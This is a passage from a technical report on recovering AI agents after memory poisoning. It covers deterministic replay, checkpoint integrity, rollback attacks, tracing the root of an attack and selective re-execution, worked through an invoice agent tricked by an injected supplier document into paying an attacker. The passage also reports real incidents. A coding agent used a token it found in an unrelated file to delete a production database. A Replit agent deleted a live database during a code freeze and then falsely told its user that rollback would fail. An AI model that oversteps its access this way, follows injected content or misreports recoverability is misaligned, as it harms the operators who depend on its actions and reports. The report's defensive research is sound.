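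That order depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. Processing the same batch again would give exactly the same numbers, but no user controls what other people send at the same moment. The rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and all later text builds on that choice.

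Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Such changes can also alter the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. If the invoice agent's decisions changed at the same rate and independently of each other, re-executing its 51 honest steps would change at least one decision about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because paying invoices is quite different from solving mathematics problems, and agents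 often run at temperatures above zero, where outputs vary more.

The model itself may also have changed. Companies that host models update and withdraw them, often without keeping every old version available. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, therefore does not guarantee that calling a hosted model again will reproduce its earlier output. In the report's formula, an update to the model changes f, so even a perfect record of x and ξ doesn't ensure the same answer when the model has to compute it again.

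### Deterministic serving in 2026

Operators who run a model on their own servers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic, so that each request's sums follow the same order in every batch. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. The change slowed serving. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

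SGLang added a deterministic mode the same month. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), one set of 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The mode also works at temperatures above zero, because a recorded seed fixes the random choices. It was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. vLLM, another widely used serving program, now has a similar mode, and its *batch invariance* documentation lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors.

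These modes don't cover every way in which a server can process a request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested two variations that matter for restored agents. During the original run, the model generates its text one token at a time. After a restore, the server reads the whole saved conversation in large blocks, and may or may not find parts of it in its cache. The study compared the model's scores for all possible next tokens and counted a match only if every bit was the same. The table shows the number of matches. FA3 and Triton are two software implementations of one part of the model's calculation.

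| Serving program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B: generated or read in blocks | Llama 3.1 8B: with or without cache | Gemma 3 4B: generated or read in blocks | Gemma 3 4B: with or without cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
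| SGLang, normal | 59 of 384 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these figures overstate how often an agent would act differently. Operators should still test the exact model and settings they use. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and caching can't affect its results. It is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic one.

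Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, reduces the slowdown from deterministic serving by keeping most of the fast kernels but preventing the server from choosing between them according to the current batch. On two models, each running on four processors, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent guarantees reproducible output only while the hardware, software version and settings stay the same, so the log should record these too. *BlockLock* (2026) takes a simpler approach, keeping the size and layout of the batch constant so that it can use unmodified kernels.

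By late 2026, a company that runs its own model can get the same answer to the same request with modest overhead, while a company that uses a hosted model depends on what its provider offers. For the invoice agent, deterministic serving would help reproduce legitimate steps whose outputs are missing from the log. But it would also reproduce the decision at step 83 if the false note were still in the prompt.

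### Replaying the compromised run

Suppose the operator loads checkpoint 40 into an isolated copy of the harness and faithfully replays steps 41 to 100. At step 47, the replayer returns the supplier's document with the attacker's bank details. At step 52, it returns the model's recorded output, and the harness writes the false note again. At step 83, the harness receives the recorded decision to pay and calls the payment tool, but the replayer returns the bank's old confirmation, so no money moves this time. Because the replay is faithful, at step 100 the agent is in exactly the state it was in when the alarm went off, including the false note.

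This makes faithful replay useful for diagnosis. The harness saved a state only every 20 steps, but the operator can stop the replay after any step and examine the agent's memory. By checking the midpoint of the remaining steps each time, they need at most six checks to find which of the 60 steps introduced the new account number. A text search of the log might find the number faster, but replay can also recover information that the harness computed and never logged, such as which other notes were candidates when it selected the false one.

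A complete log can also make up for infrequent checkpoints, because the operator can replay it to rebuild work done before the attack. Steps 41 to 46 came before the document, so their recorded outputs are still valid. Replaying them brings the agent to a clean s₄₆ without calling the model. That leaves the operator with 54 steps to deal with instead of 60, the same number as if the harness had saved a checkpoint after every step.

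Replay stops being exact when the operator removes the document, because the model's recorded output after reading it answered a prompt that no longer exists. The agent has to produce that output again, along with the note, the payment decision and every other output that depended on the document. *ReVirt* reports the same limit when someone runs new commands inside a replayed machine.

Replaying answers in their original order would be dangerous here. If the operator deleted the document from step 47, the replayer would still return the old model output at step 52, including the attacker's bank details, and the harness would write the false note from the log. A replayer that matches fingerprints would detect the changed prompt and stop. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which uses recorded runs to test alternative decisions, similarly accepts a replay only if the recorded outputs cover everything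 the alternative depends on.

ActiveGraph handles a change by creating a fork, a new run that shares the original's history up to a chosen event. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, ActiveGraph takes the first 149 steps from the log and runs the rest live. For the invoice agent, a fork at step 47 would remove the document's influence on later steps, as long as no other source brought the note back. But it would also rerun the 45 legitimate steps that came after the document, and some might turn out differently. NovaFabric has an experimental mode for testing a change in a replay, but it passes only changed model outputs to the agent, not changed tool results such as an empty inbox at step 47.

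The operator could keep the recorded outputs of those 45 steps if nothing the steps relied on has changed, and re-execute only the affected steps. Matching fingerprints is not enough to identify the affected steps. If the harness puts a list of all recent memory notes into every prompt, removing the false note also changes the prompts of unaffected steps, so the replayer rejects outputs that may still be valid. The replayer may also reuse an output it should reject. For example, one of the nine affected steps might be a balance check after the false payment. The request to the bank would be the same with or without the attack, so the replayer would return the recorded balance, even though the balance without the attack would be higher by the stolen amount. If the agent had postponed an honest supplier's invoice because of the low balance, the replay would keep the delay.

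## Deciding which checkpoint and log to trust

An operator who restores a checkpoint and replays the log relies on both being sound. An attacker who reached the storage could have altered either, and even an unaltered checkpoint may already contain the attack. The operator therefore has to answer three questions about a checkpoint before restoring it.

| Question | What could be wrong in the invoice agent | What helps to answer it |
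|---|---|---|
| Is the checkpoint genuine? | Someone has edited the supplier notes inside checkpoint 40 | A signature |
| Is it the version it is said to be? | Someone has put an old memory file in place of the newest one | A record of the latest version, kept out of the attacker's reach |
| Does it predate the compromise? | Checkpoint 60 is genuine and correctly labelled, but it contains the note from step 52 | An investigation that finds the root |

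The log also has to be genuine and complete. Unlike the checkpoint, it should cover the period of the attack, because investigators need it to find out what happened.

### What a signature proves

To sign a checkpoint, the harness computes a hash of the checkpoint's contents and combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these contents. If an attacker edits a supplier note in checkpoint 40, the signature no longer matches. This protection fails if the secret key is in a file the agent can read, because an attacker who controls the agent could then sign the altered checkpoint.

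An old checkpoint's signature remains valid after newer checkpoints are saved. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011), a design for protecting small isolated programs, describes an attack in which someone gives a program an old copy of its own state. The copy passes every cryptographic check, but using it could, for example, undo a password change. Including the step number in the signature prevents an attacker from relabelling checkpoint 60 as checkpoint 40, but the attacker can still delete everything after checkpoint 40 and present that checkpoint as the latest state.

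The restored vendor approval described earlier was an attack of this kind. Jin and colleagues tested it and the rug pull against their own system, ElephantAgent, and five other defences: MemLineage, A-MemGuard, tool pinning, ACE and Tool Result Parsing. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in ten trials.

| Defence | What it checks | Changed tool description (rug pull) | Old state restored |
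|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | The signature and origin of each memory entry | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Whether conclusions drawn from different memories agree | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Whether each tool description still matches the approved hash | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | How information flows through a plan made from trusted input | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Which parts of a tool's result the task needs | 8 | 10 |
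| ElephantAgent | Whether the agent's state matches the latest entry in an outside ledger | 0 | 0 |

MemLineage failed because every entry in the old state still had a valid signature. Tool pinning rejected all the changed descriptions, but the attacker's rollback restored the old list of approved hashes along with the old memory, so everything matched. A-MemGuard stopped three attacks because its model happened to classify the outdated policy as unsafe for the task. A rollback also reverts any reference that the harness stores with the state, so the operator has to keep one somewhere else.

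### Protecting the log

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. For each new entry eᵢ, the logging software computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. If an attacker deletes the entry for step 47 from the invoice agent's log, the hash stored with step 48 no longer fits, and neither does any later one.

However, an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the hashes from step 47 onward. They can also cut off the end of the log, since the shorter chain is still valid. The operator can limit both attacks by regularly copying the latest hash to a separate system. If the last copied hash is from step 80, any change to the first 80 entries will show, but the attacker could still invent the last 20. Copying the hash after every step would protect those entries too.

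Write-once storage prevents damage that a hash chain can only detect. The storage service blocks any change to a file, or its deletion, until a set date, even if the request comes with the password used to create the file. This protects checkpoints as well as logs, but it also preserves poisoned checkpoints. The operator needs to control the retention settings from an account that the agent can't use.

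Neither method shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. An attacker who controls the harness can have it log a false document at step 47, and the chain will protect the false entry. This is another reason to keep the recorder out of the attacker's reach. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works on agent traces and provenance and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering.

### Keeping a reference out of reach

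The simplest way to detect an old state is to keep a counter in tamper-resistant hardware. The program raises the counter with every change and writes the new value into its saved state, so any saved state with a number below the counter is out of date. But if the computer crashes after the program raises the counter to 53 and before it saves state 53, the newest saved state is number 52. The program will then reject every saved state, including the newest.

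Parno and colleagues solved this by replacing the counter in the protected hardware with a short summary of all the requests the program has received. After a crash, the program accepts the previous state only with the same request it was processing when it crashed. Because the program is deterministic, it produces the same result again, so an attacker gains nothing by forcing a crash. Faithful replay relies on the same principle. An agent would fit the scheme only if the harness treated the recorded model outputs as part of the request, because a live model could answer differently the second time.

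Security chips of that period were also slow and wore out. Parno and colleagues put the life of the chips' protected memory at about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A version of Memoir that needs a backup power supply writes to this memory only twice each time the computer starts.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) instead has several machines keep track of each other's latest state. An attacker must reset all the participating machines to pass off an old state as current. An operator can get part of this benefit without special hardware by sending the number and hash of each new checkpoint to a service that the agent's credentials don't give access to.

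### How ElephantAgent checks the state

ElephantAgent applies this idea to agents. It hashes the parts of the state that the model treats as a basis for its decisions:

- the tools' names, descriptions, formats and permissions;
- the system prompt, instruction files and skills;
- the transcript, including tool results;
- the agent's notes and other files that the user has chosen to protect.

A program called the Context Guard compares this hash with a ledger on other machines. Both the guard and the ledger run in trusted execution environments, which are areas that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. For each user query, the guard takes the following steps:

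1. It hashes the current state and asks the ledger for its latest entry. The request includes a new random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply.
2. If the step number and the hash both match, the guard passes this exact state to the model. If not, it stops the query.
3. After the model and the tools have finished, the guard works out the next state without saving it, and stores an encrypted record of the intended change.
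4. It sends the new hash to the ledger, which accepts only the next number in the sequence and returns a signed receipt.
5. Only then does the guard make the change in the local files. In the tested version, it also saves a snapshot.

Jin and colleagues call this order "commit-before-finalize". It avoids the hardware counter's crash problem because the guard stores the intended change before it contacts the ledger. After a crash, the guard reads the ledger's latest entry. If the new hash is there, the guard completes the change. Otherwise, it discards the change. The procedure covers only the agent's own state. The tools have already acted by step 3, so a crash could still lead to a double payment.

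The guard would normally treat a user's edit to an instruction file as tampering, so the user has to approve the exact old and new contents.

To recover from an attack, the user runs a command that checks the receipt and snapshot of each recorded step. The command then gives the verified history to an auditor, either a person or a model. The auditor identifies the first step where unwanted content entered the state. The guard then loads the latest snapshot before that step, checks it again, and starts a new ledger with it.

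It also closes the old ledger with a final entry that no state can match. Without this entry, an attacker could keep a copy of the infected state and restore it after the recovery, and it would still match the old ledger's latest entry. Jin and colleagues tried 140 attacks on the mechanism itself, including this one, fake ledgers, altered snapshots and deliberately timed crashes, and all of them failed.

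The median recovery command took 1.80 seconds, including 1.61 seconds to verify the identity of the ledger service. In 50 coding trials, the protected agent completed every task and took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long as the unprotected one, after the researchers removed the variation in the model's response time. The guard adds more time as the state grows, because it hashes the whole state each time. At 2.9 MB, a step took 97 milliseconds instead of 23, excluding the model's work.

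The guarantee requires that the processor's isolation holds, nothing bypasses the guard, the ledger never drops or reorders entries, and the signing keys stay secret. It also requires that the attacker doesn't control the model or the connection to it, that the user approves a clean state at the start, and that the auditor is honest and competent. An attacker can still stop the agent by blocking the ledger or deleting the local snapshots, since encryption reveals changes but doesn't prevent deletion.

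ElephantAgent also wouldn't have stopped the attack on the invoice agent. The false document arrived through the mail tool and the agent wrote the note itself, so the ledger would have recorded both as authorised changes. The hash also excludes most workspace files, because ordinary programs constantly rewrite them. Jin and colleagues changed one such file between two queries, and its contents reached the agent as a normal tool result in all ten trials. In these cases, the ledger helps by giving the operator a history they can trust when looking for the root.

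### Backups that the agent can delete

Proving that a checkpoint is genuine does not help if the checkpoint is gone. In 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, which took nine seconds.

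Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

According to Crane, the backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, though it eventually recovered it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups.

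No attacker was involved in this case, but anyone who hijacked an agent with such a token could delete the backups on purpose. The operator should therefore keep at least one set of checkpoints under credentials that are not on the agent's machine. An executive of the backup company Commvault, which has a commercial interest, gives similar advice in ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a project.

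A restore can also destroy backups. When a Railway customer restores a volume backup, the service removes all newer ones. If the operator of the invoice agent restored too old a backup on such a service, they couldn't try a later one and would lose evidence of the attack. They should copy everything before the first restore. Railway also offers a method that builds the recovered database next to the existing one, which it leaves untouched.

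The agent is an unreliable source on whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, an agent on Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin recalled the agent saying it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

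A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the agent had hallucinated the answer. Replit has since made its agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. After an attack, the attacker could also have caused what the agent says about its backups, so the operator should get the list of checkpoints directly from the storage service.

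The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. In a detailed confession, the PocketOS agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. It wrote this after the deletion, in answer to a question, so the confession is only a lead to check against the log.

### Finding the root

Investigators usually start from the damage and work backwards. BackTracker (2003) did this for ordinary computers. It logged which processes started other processes and which files they read or wrote. Given a suspicious file, it searched the log for every process that could have influenced the file, then for everything that could have influenced those processes, and so on. It ignored influences that came too late. For example, if a program read a file at noon, a change to the file at one o'clock can't have affected what the program read.

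The invoice agent's operator can do the same with the provenance records, starting from the false payment:

- **Step 83:** the model's context contained the invoice, the supplier note, the system prompt and the tool descriptions.
- **Step 52:** the agent wrote the supplier note while the supplier's document was in its context.
- **Step 47:** the document came from the mailbox, so this branch of the trail leaves the system here.

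The search doesn't reach the second agent's copy of the note from step 70, because that copy didn't affect the payment. The operator finds it later, when tracing forward from the document as the first stage of removing the attacker's influence.

Tracing backwards gives the operator a list of possible causes but doesn't show which one was responsible, because a model can draw on anything in its context. If each step used 20 items, and each of those came from a step that used 20 others, there could be up to 400 candidates two steps back. The list stays short for the invoice agent because it handles each invoice in a fresh context, but the operator still has to check the invoice, the system prompt and the tool descriptions as well as the note. A phone call to the supplier would settle whether the bank details are correct, as long as the operator doesn't take the number from the suspicious document.

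The trail may also have gaps, because attackers delete logs. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the missing links in ordinary system logs. A conventional program then compares each proposal with records the attacker didn't delete, such as network connections and file identifiers. If too little evidence is left, HunterAgent stops searching and reports this.

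Across four sets of attack data, HunterAgent reached an average F1 score of 86.1%, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of real links found. Its rate of invented paths was 6.4%, compared with 61.5% for an unconstrained approach. With 70% of the relevant logs deleted, HunterAgent found fewer links, but at least 84% of those it reported were correct. In 95.7% of these investigations, it stopped safely instead of making up a chain of events.

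The method requires at least one independent source of records to survive. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on agent logs, but an agent's operator often has such sources. For example, the bank keeps its own record of payments and the mail server keeps its own record of messages, both outside the harness.

Language models can also search an agent's history for the first bad step. In the ElephantAgent tests, GPT-6 Astra, acting as the auditor, identified the correct step in all ten sessions with an injected instruction and all ten trials with the altered workspace file. It raised no alarm in ten clean sessions.

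This test was easy, however. Each session had only five recorded steps. The injected text was an overt request to the agent, and Jin and colleagues had told the auditor to look for instructions that departed from the intended ones. A letter with a supplier's new bank details and a request to note them would be harder to spot among 100 steps, because it looks like many genuine letters.

Scores have been much lower on longer and less obvious cases. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark built from failed runs of multi-agent systems, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better, but the failures in Who&When were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can make the decisive step look harmless. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance, so there is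 little basis for estimating how often an auditor would find the false document.

### Choosing a checkpoint under uncertainty

An operator who can't identify the root with certainty has to weigh lost work against the risk of restoring the attack. For each checkpoint, the expected cost is

expected cost = steps lost + P × damage

P is the probability that the compromise happened at or before the checkpoint. The damage is the harm that would result from putting a compromised agent back to work, measured in steps so that it can be added to the lost work. For example, if a step is worth one euro, a false payment of 5,000 euros counts as 5,000 steps of damage.

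Suppose the operator suspects that the document from step 47 caused the compromise but hasn't confirmed it. They estimate a 0.70 probability that checkpoint 60 is compromised. They give checkpoint 0 a probability of 0.01 because the cause could be older, such as tampering with the agent before its first checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Steps lost | P | Expected cost if the damage is 500 | Expected cost if the damage is 5,000 |
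|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | 105 | **150** |
| 20 | 80 | 0.02 | 90 | 180 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.05 | **85** | 310 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.70 | 390 | 3,540 |

With a damage of 500, checkpoint 40 is the best choice. With a damage of 5,000, the operator should go back to checkpoint 0, even though checkpoint 40 is 95% likely to be clean. Going from 40 to 20 adds 20 steps and lowers the probability of compromise by 0.03, so it is worthwhile once the damage exceeds 20 / 0.03, or about 667. Going from 20 to 0 is worthwhile above 2,000. Checkpoint 60 would be the best choice only if the damage were below about 31. The damage might be close to that low for an agent that drafts internal summaries, but not for one that can make payments.

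The probabilities are guesses, so the operator should check whether somewhat different values would change the choice. The calculation also counts all the dropped steps as lost. If the operator can keep the legitimate ones, restoring an older checkpoint loses much less work.

Further investigation can save more work than it takes. Suppose the damage is 5,000 steps and an audit shows that the supplier's document was almost certainly the root, which lowers the probability for checkpoint 40 from 0.05 to 0.01. Restoring checkpoint 40 would then have an expected loss of 60 + 50 = 110 steps, compared with 150 for the best choice before the audit. An audit with this result is worth up to 40 steps of work.

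An attacker can make the choice harder by waiting. If the false note might have been in memory long before the agent used it, the date of the payment is little help in dating the attack. The probabilities for checkpoints 0, 20, 40 and 60 might then be 0.01, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. With a damage of 500, the expected costs would be 105, 230, 310 and 440, so checkpoint 0 would be best even though the damage is unchanged.

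If the harness had already deleted checkpoints 0, 20 and 40, checkpoint 60 would be the earliest one left. In the first example, its expected loss is 390, over four times that of checkpoint 40. Setting up a new agent from trusted software would probably be better, even though it would mean giving up everything the old one had learned.

Railway reduces this effect by offering daily backups kept for six days, weekly ones kept for a month and monthly ones kept for three months. Suppose a customer uses all three and discovers an attack after ten days. All the daily backups were made after the attack, and the newest clean weekly one may be up to seven days older than the attack, so the customer could lose 17 days of work. If they discover the attack after five weeks, they need a monthly backup and could lose 65 days. If they discover it after more than 60 days, there may be no clean backup left.

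It also helps to review some checkpoints before any alarm. Jin and colleagues recommend doing this periodically because an attack may go unnoticed for a long time. If the operator had reviewed checkpoint 40 at step 45, before the supplier's document arrived, they would have had a recent state with a low P when the alarm went off.

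## Removing the attacker's influence while keeping honest work

Loading checkpoint 40 discards 51 steps of honest work, and rerunning all 60 steps live takes many model calls and may change honest decisions. Selective recovery removes only what was derived from the attacker's document and reruns only the steps that the document affected. The idea comes from research on ordinary servers and desktop computers.

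### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, gave the administrators of an e-mail server a way to undo mistakes. The administrators first rewind the whole system, including its operating system, to a state saved before the damage. Then they repair the cause, for example a spam filter that has been deleting real mail. Finally, they replay the messages and user commands that arrived after that state was saved, so that the corrected filter processes the mail again.

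The system rewinds by restoring a copy of the disk, then replays the users' requests. If it replayed the recorded disk changes instead, it would overwrite the repair with the old, faulty results. A relay between the users and the server therefore logs what each user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, but not how the server did it. The administrator can remove or change entries in this log before the replay.

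This preserves honest work, but it repeats every request since the saved state, whether or not the damage affected it. Repeating requests takes little work on a mail server, but the invoice agent would have to call the model again for all 60 steps.

### Retro

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, avoided most of this repetition with Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. During normal operation, Retro saves periodic copies of the files and logs what each program reads and changes. These records form a graph that links every action to the data it used and produced. After an attack, the administrator tells Retro which action let the attacker in, and Retro takes the following steps:

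1. It replaces that action with a harmless one. For example, it turns the attacker's change to a file into a change of zero bytes.
2. It restores the files that the action changed from an earlier copy.
3. It goes through all later actions that used those files, in their original order.
4. If an action changed a restored file, Retro repeats the change to rebuild the file.
5. If an action read a restored file, Retro compares what the action would read now with what it read originally. If the two are the same, Retro skips the action. If they differ, it re-executes the action and follows the consequences in the same way.

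The comparison in step 5 keeps the repair from spreading to the whole computer. Suppose an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to the password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, logs in later. The login program reads the same file, so a system that tracked only files would treat Alice's whole session as affected. Retro also records the function call that looked up Alice's entry. It repeats this one call and, because the entry is the same as before, leaves the rest of her session alone.

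Kim and colleagues recorded a real attack on a decoy server in which the intruder changed the administrator's password. Retro repaired one process, two function calls and four files. With the comparisons switched off, it repaired 430 processes, 20 function calls and 274 files. The comparisons made no difference in another test, where the attacker had replaced the login program. Retro repaired 530 processes either way, because every later login had run the attacker's code.

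Retro repaired the computer after all ten attacks that the researchers tried. Six repairs needed no help. In two, the administrator had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, the repair affected network sessions that Retro couldn't repeat by itself. Logging slowed a website for conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Under the heaviest workloads, the slowdown reached 127% and the logs 150 GB a day.

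Re-executing actions can also change things that have nothing to do with the attack. The computer had given Alice the next free user number after Eve's. With Eve's account gone, repeating the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different number, and Retro would have had to redo everything she did afterwards. The researchers solved this by making Retro try the original number first.

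An agent would have this problem much more often, because a model that writes a note again will probably word it differently. Every later step that read the note would then seem affected. The harness could avoid this by storing facts, such as a supplier's account number, in separate fields and comparing only the fields each step used.

### Separating requests on a busy server

On a busy web server, many requests share the same files and database connections, so a graph like Retro's links almost everything to everything else. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates the requests first. It marks in the system log where the server works on each request. It follows any programs that a malicious request started, and identifies the request's database operations by which connection it used and when. Then it restores clean copies of the files and the database and replays the recorded operations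 except the attacker's.

Peng and colleagues tested Ancora in 20 attack scenarios on ten web applications with up to 150 simultaneous connections. Ancora recovered correctly for 99.9% of requests, where a request counted as correct only if exactly the right set of operations was restored. In one attack, it identified the two malicious operations among 5,398 database writes and found the attacker's hidden file among 2,128 file changes. An older system based on machine learning wrongly removed 13 legitimate writes and missed the file. Ancora increased response times by up to 19.8%.

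Ancora replays honest operations as the server recorded them. If an honest request had copied something the attacker wrote, the replay would apparently write the copy back. The invoice agent does this at step 83, when it processes a genuine invoice using the false note. Its operator needs both Ancora's separation of one piece of work from another and Retro's re-execution of honest steps that used bad data.

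### The method for agents

Uyar adapted selective recovery to an agent's memory. Whenever the harness stores an item, it also stores a list of the item's parents, which are the messages, tool results and memory entries that the item was made from. Together, these lists form the provenance graph. The operator supplies the suspected roots, and the harness proceeds as follows:

```
recover(roots):
    revoked = the roots and every item that descends from them
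    for each step that produced a revoked item, in the original order:
        inputs = the step's original inputs without the revoked items,
                 plus any clean replacements made so far
        if these inputs are not enough to repeat the step soundly:
            restore the last checkpoint before the roots
            re-execute everything after it, and stop
        re-execute the step on these inputs and store the result
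```

Uyar's version repeats only the steps that write to memory, because the agent in the experiment could otherwise only search and read files. The invoice agent also makes payments and sends messages, so the pseudocode also counts an action's result as an item. The table applies the pseudocode to the nine affected steps, including some that the example has not yet resolved.

| Step | In the original run | In the recovery |
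|---|---|---|
| 47 | The agent opens the attacker's document | The document is no longer in the inbox |
| 52 | It writes a note with the false bank details | It writes no such note |
| 70 | The second agent copies the note | The second agent keeps the old details |
| 82 | The invoice agent looks up the supplier | It gets the old details |
| 83 | It pays the attacker's account | It prepares a payment to the old account, which the harness holds back |
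| 84 | It records the invoice as paid | It records the invoice as awaiting a decision |
| 85 | It tells the supplier that the money is on its way | It drafts a new message, which the harness holds back |
| 91 | It checks the bank balance | It gets the current balance |
| 92 | It postpones another invoice because the balance is low | It decides again |

The agent re-executes nine steps instead of 60, and the other 51 keep their recorded results. The operator doesn't need to load checkpoint 40 unless the method falls back to a full rollback. The method of Yao and colleagues would take 54 steps, because it goes back to the first affected step and runs forward from there. During recovery, their system also simulates tool calls that have real consequences, such as step 83, instead of executing them, and it uses each call's identifier to prevent the same effect from happening twice.

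The graph contains steps 91 and 92 only if the harness treats the bank account as an item that payments change and balance checks read. If the harness records only memory reads and writes, the graph doesn't link the false payment to the low balance, and the recovery leaves the postponement in place.

Some steps can't be repeated just by removing the attacker's content from their inputs. For these, the fallback is to return the agent to the checkpoint and have it work forward from there. Suppose the attacker's document sent the agent looking through old contracts, and the agent later wrote a note about what it found. The log doesn't show which files the agent would have opened otherwise, so the harness doesn't have the right inputs for writing the note again.

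### What the experiment measured

Uyar tested the method on eight task chains of four sessions each. The attack enters the agent's memory in the first session, and the agent does honest work in the second. After recovery, the third session tests whether the attack still works, and the fourth tests whether the agent still knows harmless facts from earlier. Each chain ran with two types of memory. Retrieval memory keeps separate entries and looks up the relevant ones, while a rolling summary is a single text that the agent keeps rewriting. Each attack also had an explicit and a stealthy version, for a total of 32 compromised histories. The table shows the results for the explicit attacks.

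| Method | Attack still works | Accuracy on harmless facts | Model calls, retrieval memory | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete only the root | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Erase all memory | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke descendants without re-executing | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full rollback | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective recovery | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

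With retrieval memory, selective recovery preserved as much as a full rollback and needed 9 model calls instead of 17. Runs with no recovery made 8 calls, presumably for the two test sessions, so the recovery itself took about 1 call instead of 9. Revoking the descendants without re-executing anything also stopped the attack, but the agent lost all the harmless facts.

With rolling summaries, selective recovery fell back to a full rollback every time, probably because the agent makes each summary from the previous one. Every summary after the attack therefore derives from it, leaving no clean entries to build on. Storing memory in small pieces also helps before anything has been re-executed. Lin and colleagues report that the score for answering questions from the surviving memories fell from 27.8 to 13.8 when each memory summarised a whole session, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when each covered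 four turns of conversation.

These tests used a fixed program in place of a language model so anyone could reproduce them exactly. Uyar also ran two of the chains three times each with a real model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using retrieval memory and explicit attacks. The attack worked in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with selective recovery, where the agent also answered both sets of test questions correctly. In the earlier travel example, the harness revoked four items and re-executed two memory writes. It removed the instruction to consult the restricted document but kept the fact about reimbursement, although the agent had saved both in the same session.

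This experiment was small and used one simple agent, and the harness received the correct roots in advance, usually a single malicious file. The stealthy attacks had little lasting effect even without recovery, so they tested the method only weakly. Live runs with rolling summaries were unstable. The results show that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a large agent with a hidden attack.

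There is little other evidence for comparison. None of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Lin and colleagues describe a similar method from 2026 that keeps an item if an independent source also supports it. That method improved recovery and reduced the resources it required, but some faults came back later.

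### Why the method works if its premises hold

Uyar gives a short proof that selective recovery removes the influence of the roots from the agent's stored state. It rests on four premises:

1. All influence from one session on a later one passes through recorded items.
2. The provenance of these items is complete.
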